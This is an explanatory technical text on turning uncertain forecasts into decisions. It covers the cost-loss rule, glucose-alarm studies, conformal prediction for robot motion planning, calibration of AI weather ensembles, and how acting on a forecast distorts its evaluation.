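The simplest rule for acting on a forecast compares two costs. Suppose that shutting a machine down for an hour costs C, and that overheating would cause a loss L, which the shutdown prevents. If p is the probability that the machine overheats when nobody acts, carrying on costs pL on average. Shutting down is cheaper when

p > C / L.

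With a cost of 1 and a loss of 20, the threshold is 5%. The twelve intervals in the earlier machine example allow any chance of a crossing from 2.3% to 27.3%, so they don't determine which action to take.

| How the steps relate | Chance of a crossing | Average loss from carrying on | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockstep | 2.3% | 0.46 | Carry on |
| Blocks of three | 8.8% | 1.76 | Shut down |
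| Independent | 24.1% | 4.83 | Shut down |
| Never two at once | 27.3% | 5.46 | Shut down |

If the operator assumes the steps are independent when they move in lockstep, the operator shuts down at a cost of 1, when carrying on would have cost 0.46. If the operator assumes lockstep when the steps move in blocks of three, the cost is 1.76 instead of 1. In the last row, assuming lockstep raises the cost from 1 to 5.46.

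Many systems skip the probability and act when an interval reaches the limit. This rule also implies a trade-off between false alarms and missed events. The upper end of a 90% interval is the 0.95 quantile, so the system acts when the chance of passing the limit at that step exceeds 5%. For the machine, the upper end is 96.4 °C at every step, which is below the limit, so the system never acts, however likely the temperature is to pass the limit at some point in the hour.

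An error in the intervals matters when it moves the probability of overheating across the threshold for shutting down. If the machine's true standard deviation is 15 °C instead of the stated 10 °C, the chance of exceeding 100 °C at one step is 9.1% instead of 2.3%, and shutting down is the cheaper action in every row of the table.

L should include only the loss that acting avoids, which depends on the time left. If sugar eaten ten minutes before a low prevents only half the harm, the loss avoided is 10 and the threshold rises to 10%. The rule also compares acting now with never acting, but waiting five minutes for a sharper forecast may be better if the wearer would still have time to eat.

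### Glucose alarms at a fixed false-alarm rate

Evaluators of low-glucose alarms rarely have an agreed penalty for a false alarm, so they fix the number of false alarms and count the lows that the alarm catches. Namazi and Shakeri did this with eight trained forecasters, using four clinical trials with 643 participants in total. They tuned each alarm's cutoff to give two false alarms per patient per day and tested the alarms on 132 of the participants. They counted a low as caught only if the alarm came at least 15 minutes before the low began.

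The forecasters caught an average of 67.6% of episodes in general, but only 49.5% of those that began within 30 minutes of an insulin dose. They caught a smaller share of these episodes in all 32 combinations of forecaster and trial, and the difference was statistically clear in 19. Results were worst in the trial with children aged two to five, where the best forecaster caught 49.5% of all episodes.

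Timing may explain part of the gap. If an episode starts ten minutes after a dose, a 15-minute warning has to come five minutes before the dose, when the forecaster has no record of it. Using one cutoff in all situations may also contribute. A forecaster with good intervals could widen them after a dose and raise the alarm earlier, but the study didn't test this because all its forecasts were single values.

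Average accuracy was a poor guide to which forecaster gave the best warnings. The table shows four forecasters on the largest trial, where their false-alarm rates were almost the same.

| Forecaster | Typical error at 60 minutes | Episodes caught | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU, a recurrent network | 24.1 mg/dL | 79.3% | 2.22 |
| AttenGluco, an attention network | 24.2 mg/dL | 79.9% | 2.22 |
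| DLinear, a linear model | 26.4 mg/dL | 85.5% | 2.22 |
| Last reading repeated | 31.2 mg/dL | 66.5% | 2.13 |

In the two trials that enrolled only children, the GRU and AttenGluco had both the smaller errors and the better warnings.

The cost–loss rule can rank alarms directly. Prendin, Streicher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a decision support system for post bariatric hypoglycaemia*, tested alarms for people whose glucose drops sharply after meals, a complication of weight-loss surgery. The test data contained 167 episodes, defined as glucose below 54 mg/dL. The best alarm used a simple autoregressive model that relies mostly on the last three readings. It caught 84% of the episodes, with a median warning of ten minutes, and 64% of its alarms were correct.

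Suppose again that each alarm costs 1, a missed episode costs 20, and an alarm in time prevents all the harm.

| Alarm | Alarms given | Episodes missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 167 | 3,340 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 145 | 67 | 1,485 |
| Boosted trees (LightGBM) | 157 | 61 | 1,377 |
| Autoregressive model | 219 | 26 | 739 |

The counts follow from the published percentages. Prendin and colleagues tuned each alarm's cutoff to maximise the F1 score, which gives equal weight to the share of episodes caught and the share of alarms that are correct. Under the relative harms assumed here, catching one more episode would justify up to 19 more false alarms, so a less strict cutoff might reduce the total harm. The harms are harder to weigh in practice, partly because wearers start to ignore an alarm that is often wrong.

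### Forecasts that ignore insulin

An automatic pump or a clinician choosing a dose needs a forecast that responds correctly to insulin. In *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues (2026) tested whether *digital twins*, models of one patient that people could use to try out treatments in simulation, respond this way. For each of 13 people in Manchester, the team trained a recurrent network on the first 60% of the person's record, chose the best version on the next 20%, and tested it on the rest. They repeated this with 12 people from a public American dataset.

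The networks predicted one five-minute step at a time and used their own predictions as input for later steps. At 60 and 120 minutes, every network had a larger error than a forecast that repeats the last reading. Training the most accurate network on its own multi-step predictions did not change this. Repeating the last reading cannot help choose a dose, because the forecast is the same whatever dose the patient takes.

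All of Namazi and Shakeri's trained forecasters beat that baseline an hour ahead. Their models learned from many patients at once, which may explain the difference. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute their result to errors that build up during autoregressive prediction, and don't claim the same result for models that predict all steps directly.

They then gave each twin a range of insulin doses and measured how its two-hour forecast changed per unit. Training penalized one version for predicting that more insulin would raise glucose or that more carbohydrate would lower it.

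| Network | Change per unit, Manchester | Change per unit, second dataset | Doses that lowered predicted glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the penalty | −5.2 mg/dL | −3.4 mg/dL | 88% and 93% |
| Plain network | −2.0 mg/dL | −0.5 mg/dL | 68% and 72% |
| Same as the first, without the penalty | +0.1 mg/dL | +1.7 mg/dL | 65% and 56% |

The penalty mostly corrected the direction, but the size is still doubtful. The Manchester participants' own dosing settings assume that a unit of insulin lowers glucose by 32 mg/dL on average. Insulin works for longer than two hours, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a drop of 5 mg/dL still looks far too small. Ibrahim and colleagues claim only that the direction is plausible.

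None of these three studies checked an interval, so they don't show how often glucose falls below a stated 0.05 quantile when that quantile is close to 70 mg/dL. The cost–loss rule depends on that frequency.

### A controller that keeps clear of prediction regions

A robot among pedestrians has to choose a path as well as decide whether to act. Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, combine a neural trajectory predictor with *model predictive control*, in which the software plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. The user chooses a number of steps T and an allowed failure probability δ for the whole trip. The method works as follows:

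1. Collect recorded pedestrian trajectories. Train the predictor on some of them and keep n others for calibration.
2. For each time and each number of steps ahead, compute the distance between predicted and actual position in every calibration trajectory. If there are several pedestrians, keep the largest distance.
3. Take the k-th smallest of these n distances as the radius C, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ/T)⌉.
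4. During the trip, predict where each pedestrian will be and draw a circle of radius C around each predicted position.
5. Find the cheapest path that stays outside the circles, with an extra safety distance ε if desired.
6. Carry out the first step, observe where everyone is, and return to step 4.

By the triangle inequality, if the robot is at least C + ε from the pedestrian's predicted position and the pedestrian is within C of it, the robot is at least ε from the pedestrian. The robot carries out only the first step of each plan, so the guarantee depends only on the one-step-ahead circles. Each of these T circles fails with probability at most δ/T, so by Boole's inequality the chance that any of them fails is at most δ. The guarantee also requires that a path outside the circles exists at every step.

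In the first simulation, T was 20, δ was 5% and there were 2,000 calibration trajectories. Splitting δ over the steps means each circle must hold with probability 99.75%, so its radius is the fifth-largest of the 2,000 errors. If only one step had to be covered, its circle would need to hold with probability 95%, and the radius would be the hundredth-largest error.

The circles drawn at the start for all 20 steps were cautious. They should have contained the pedestrians in at least 95% of trips, and they did so in 498 of 500 test trips (99.6%). Errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur in the same trips, but the sum over steps counts them separately, as it did for the machine. Replanning recovers some of the performance lost to this caution. The average path score, which rises with speed and distance and is better when lower, was 367 with replanning and 414 when the robot followed its first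 plan to the end.

The second simulation put a car at a crossing with four pedestrians for 30 seconds, or 60 planning steps. A single plan for the whole drive was impossible because the circles for distant steps blocked every path. With replanning, the car broke the safety distance in one of 100 drives. The researchers had too few calibration trajectories to use T = 60 comfortably, so they used 30. A failure rate of 0.05/30 per step adds up to 10% over 60 steps, so the guarantee for the full drive is 90%, not 95%. They also used the smallest radius found at any time during the drive and let the planner violate the constraint, with a penalty, when it had no other option. Both changes weaken the guarantee further.

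A 5% chance of failure per trip is far too high for a real car. For a failure probability of one in 10,000 over 20 steps, the radius needs at least 199,999 calibration trajectories to be finite. The radius is also the same for every pedestrian at a given time and distance ahead, whether walking steadily or hesitating at the kerb.

### Remedies for caution and for unfamiliar behaviour

*Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) replaces the sum over steps with one score per trajectory, its largest scaled error, as in the whole-hour bands described earlier. Each error is divided by the largest training error at the same time and number of steps ahead. The score covers every time at which the robot plans, so the circles from all the plans all hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ. For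 δ = 5%, this needs 19 calibration trajectories, compared with 399 for a sum over 20 steps. In tests, the circles were smaller than those of Lindemann and colleagues.

If the planner finds a plan at the start, the method also ensures that it has one at every later step. By step 5, the software has produced several circles for the pedestrian's position at step 8. If all of them contain the pedestrian, a robot outside at least one is safe, so Stamouli and colleagues allow any such position. A new forecast can therefore add allowed positions but never rule out a plan that an earlier forecast allowed.

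Neither method helps when pedestrians behave unlike those in the calibration data. Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, add a monitor to detect this. They train several predictors and set a threshold that the predictors' disagreement rarely exceeds for ordinary pedestrians. When disagreement exceeds the threshold, the car stops using the forecast and avoids everywhere the pedestrian could reach at an assumed top speed.

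In simulations where pedestrians ran straight at the car, it avoided every collision and was safer than with the controller of Lindemann and colleagues. In ordinary cases it was more efficient than with a method that always uses calibrated reachable sets. The statistical guarantee limits how often the monitor flags ordinary behaviour, but not how often it misses strange behaviour, and networks trained on the same data can make the same error.

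*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) also uses a fallback, in a driving simulation. A network predicts a low quantile of the clearance to the nearest vehicle for at least ten future steps. A filter accepts only actions that keep this quantile above a margin under every traffic condition in a conformal set, and takes a cautious default action if none qualifies. The filter reduced collisions substantially. However, each constraint covers only one step, so with a quantile level of 0.05 and ten steps, the constraints alone would allow a total risk of up to 50%.

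### Better coverage and better warnings

Improving the intervals doesn't automatically improve the decision. In *Hierarchical Spatio-Temporal Attention Network with Adaptive Risk-Aware Decision for Forward Collision Warning*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) predict the paths of nearby vehicles and correct the intervals with conformalized quantile regression.

| Target coverage | Before correction | After correction |
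|---|---|---|
| 70% | 68.5% | 71.2% |
| 80% | 77.8% | 80.9% |
| 90% | 87.5% | 91.3% |

The full system, with its adaptive warning threshold, caught 89.6% of dangerous situations, and 92.8% of its warnings were correct. The study did not test the same warnings without the conformal correction, so it doesn't show that better coverage improved the warnings.

The design makes a strong link unlikely. The software combines predicted distance, time to collision, relative speed and road curvature into one risk score, and the uncertainty of the forecast only scales part of that score. The driver gets a warning when the score exceeds

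average of the last 50 scores + λ × their standard deviation.

This rule does not use a collision probability that could be compared with a cost–loss ratio. Its threshold also depends on recent scores. If a driver tailgates at a constant distance until all 50 scores are equal, the standard deviation is zero, the threshold equals the current score, and the system gives no warning.

Some of the study's numbers are hard to reconcile. The system predicts 1.2 seconds ahead but warns 2.8 seconds ahead on average. When the researchers removed the part of the network that models interactions between vehicles, the position error rose by 26%, yet the warning score stayed at 0.912. These discrepancies make the warning results weak evidence, though the coverage results are ordinary for this kind of correction.

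### Weather: correcting three AI ensembles

*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (Asch, Rossellini and colleagues, June 2026) checked 90% intervals from three leading models: Google DeepMind's GenCast, Google Research's NeuralGCM, and AIFS-ENS from the European weather centre ECMWF. It compared their five-day forecasts of temperature and 12-hour precipitation with the weather across the globe from 2022 to 2024.

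Before correction, the intervals mostly covered less than 90% of outcomes. Some of the shortfall comes from the number of sampled futures, which was 25 for AIFS-ENS, 51 for NeuralGCM and 52 to 56 for GenCast. By the earlier formula, a perfect model with 25 samples would cover only about 83%, and one with 51 about 87%. Asch and colleagues point out that the models also have errors that larger ensembles can't remove.

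The correction is a form of adaptive conformal inference. It adds a margin to both ends of the interval, keeps a separate margin for each place, variable and number of days ahead, and adjusts that margin whenever an outcome arrives. The outcome of a five-day forecast is known only five days later, but the coverage guarantee still holds, with a slightly looser bound.

After correction, average coverage was almost exactly the 90% target, coming within one percentage point in days and within a tenth of a point after about a month. The correction also worked at other coverage levels and for forecasts of one to fifteen days. The CRPS barely changed, as expected, because it responds weakly to interval width.

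Coverage was lower on extreme days, when the actual value was above the 95th percentile for that place and date. Correction helped with extreme temperatures but only marginally with extreme precipitation. Asch and colleagues conclude that the models misjudge the likelihood of extremes. This may be true, but their test can't establish it because it selects days by their outcome, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who always gave the 5th to 95th percentile range for that place and date would be perfectly calibrated overall but have 0% coverage on these days.

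The corrected intervals also lose the dependence between places and days. Estimating the chance of a three-day heatwave would require restoring it, for example with ranks from the raw ensemble, and the guarantee would not apply to that probability.

### When the action changes the outcome

The weather researchers could check their intervals against what happened because a forecast of tomorrow's temperature doesn't affect that temperature. A glucose alarm can change the outcome it predicts because people respond to it. The probability p in the cost–loss rule is the chance of harm *if nobody acts*, but a record from people who respond to alarms shows what happened when they did.

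Suppose a forecaster correctly gives a 10% chance of low blood glucose in each of 1,000 hours. The alarm goes off when the forecast reaches 5%, so the wearers eat and prevent 80 of the 100 lows that would have occurred. Lows are then recorded in only 2% of these hours, and the forecaster appears to overstate the risk fivefold. If the developer recalibrates on this record, the forecast in the same situations will fall to 2% and the alarm won't go off. The 100 lows will then occur, and the next recalibration will raise the forecast enough to trigger the alarm again.

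Online conformal methods can enter the same loop without anyone deciding to recalibrate. They narrow the interval each time the reading falls inside it, which is usually the case when the wearer has prevented a low. The lower end of the interval gradually rises until the alarms stop and the lows return.

Acting on a wrong forecast can also make it look right. If a robot predicts that a pedestrian will stop, and drives on, the pedestrian has to stop. Lindemann and colleagues exclude such effects by assuming that the robot's movements don't change how pedestrians behave. They consider this approximately true for a car that drives considerately. They couldn't check the assumption in their tests, because the car drove against pedestrian trajectories collected beforehand.

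The problem starts in the training data, where more insulin tends to be followed by higher glucose because automatic pumps deliver more when glucose is high or rising. Namazi and Shakeri measured this with a simulator of people with type 1 diabetes, in which they could run the same four hours with different doses. Under the simulated pump's normal operation, the correlation between background insulin and later glucose was +0.45. When they changed the insulin themselves and kept everything else the same, it was −0.93.

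When background insulin changed, six of the seven forecasters trained on the normal records predicted the right direction of the glucose change in fewer than 10% of cases. The seventh, DLinear, doesn't use insulin and predicted no change. A controller that relied on one of the six during a predicted low would add insulin, which would make the low worse. Good coverage on recorded data doesn't protect against this error, because the intervals could be perfectly calibrated for the pump's usual decisions and wrong for any other.

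The models did better with single doses, such as those taken with a meal, but they still chose doses poorly. A classical regression model got the direction right most often, in 85.7% of cases, yet it picked the best of 14 doses in only 6.25% of episodes. Using one fixed dose every time, selected in hindsight, would have matched the best dose in 47.5% of episodes. The four-hour window favours large doses because it leaves out lows that come later.

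### Silent trials, untreated cases and causal correction

The most direct remedy is to run the forecaster without showing anyone the result. Prendin and colleagues came close to this. Their participants wore sensors for up to 50 days but could not see their readings, and the researchers computed the alarms afterwards. No one could respond to an alarm and prevent the predicted event, which would have made a correct alarm look false.

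A silent trial doesn't show whether ten minutes' warning is enough to prevent an episode, or whether people will respond. Participants can still feel shaky and eat, and any automatic pump keeps reacting. Three of the four clinical trials that Namazi and Shakeri used had a pump system that can suspend insulin when it predicts a low, so some "false" alarms may have been correct forecasts of lows that the pump prevented. Withholding warnings is also hard to justify for people at risk of severe lows. Behaviour may change once the alarm is switched on, for example if wearers stop eating a precautionary snack before bed.

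Another option is to check the forecasts only in cases where nobody acted, but these cases are not a fair sample. Suppose the forecaster gives a 10% risk for each of 2,000 hours, which is correct on average. Half are evening hours with a true risk of 5%, when wearers respond to 90% of the alarms. The other half are night hours with a true risk of 15%, when wearers sleep through 60% of the alarms.

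| | Hours without a response | Lows in those hours | Weight per hour | Weighted lows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening | 100 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Night | 600 | 90 | 1.67 | 150 |
| Total | 700 | 95 | – | 200 |

Lows occurred in 95 of the 700 untreated hours, or 13.6%, so a correct forecaster seems to understate the risk. The last two columns apply a causal correction, *inverse probability weighting*. Each untreated hour also represents similar hours in which someone acted, so its weight is one divided by the probability that no one acted. The weighted total is 200 lows in 2,000 hours, which gives the correct rate of 10%.

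The correction works only if the record contains everything that affects both the response and the risk. If wearers tend to eat when they feel a low coming on, and nobody records the feeling, the untreated hours will be safer than they appear in the record and the estimated risk will be too low. Large weights also make the estimate noisy, and the evening figure above is based on five lows. If a pump responds every time, there are no untreated hours to weight, so the correction can't be used.

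Withholding some alarms at random solves most of these problems. Under the cost–loss rule, this does the least harm at the alarm threshold, where acting and not acting have the same average cost. If acting has a cost of 1 and an unprevented event a loss of 20, the threshold is a 5% risk. Withholding an alarm then adds 0.2 to the average cost when the risk is 6%, and 1 when it is 10%. Estimating a 5% risk with a standard error of one percentage point would take 475 withheld alarms. This may be acceptable for a furnace with a separate safety cut-out, but few parents would agree to it for a sleeping child.

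Simulators can supply the missing cases when a trial can't, as in the insulin tests, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator. The direction penalty of Ibrahim and colleagues instead adds knowledge about cause and effect during training, which fixes the sign of the response but leaves its size uncertain.

For robots, Lindemann and colleagues suggest widening the regions so they remain valid for any distribution of pedestrian behaviour close to the recorded one. In the simplest version, if the robot's presence changes the probability of any event by at most 3 percentage points, regions built for 98% still hold with probability at least 95%. The 3-point limit needs separate justification, because the recorded trajectories contain no information about how much the robot's presence changes pedestrian behaviour.

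The worst-case fallback of Contreras and colleagues uses only a pedestrian's current position and an assumed top speed. It holds however the pedestrian reacts to the car, as long as they don't exceed that speed and the car still has room to avoid the whole area they could reach. If the car always drove this way, it would stop for many people who were never going to step into the road.
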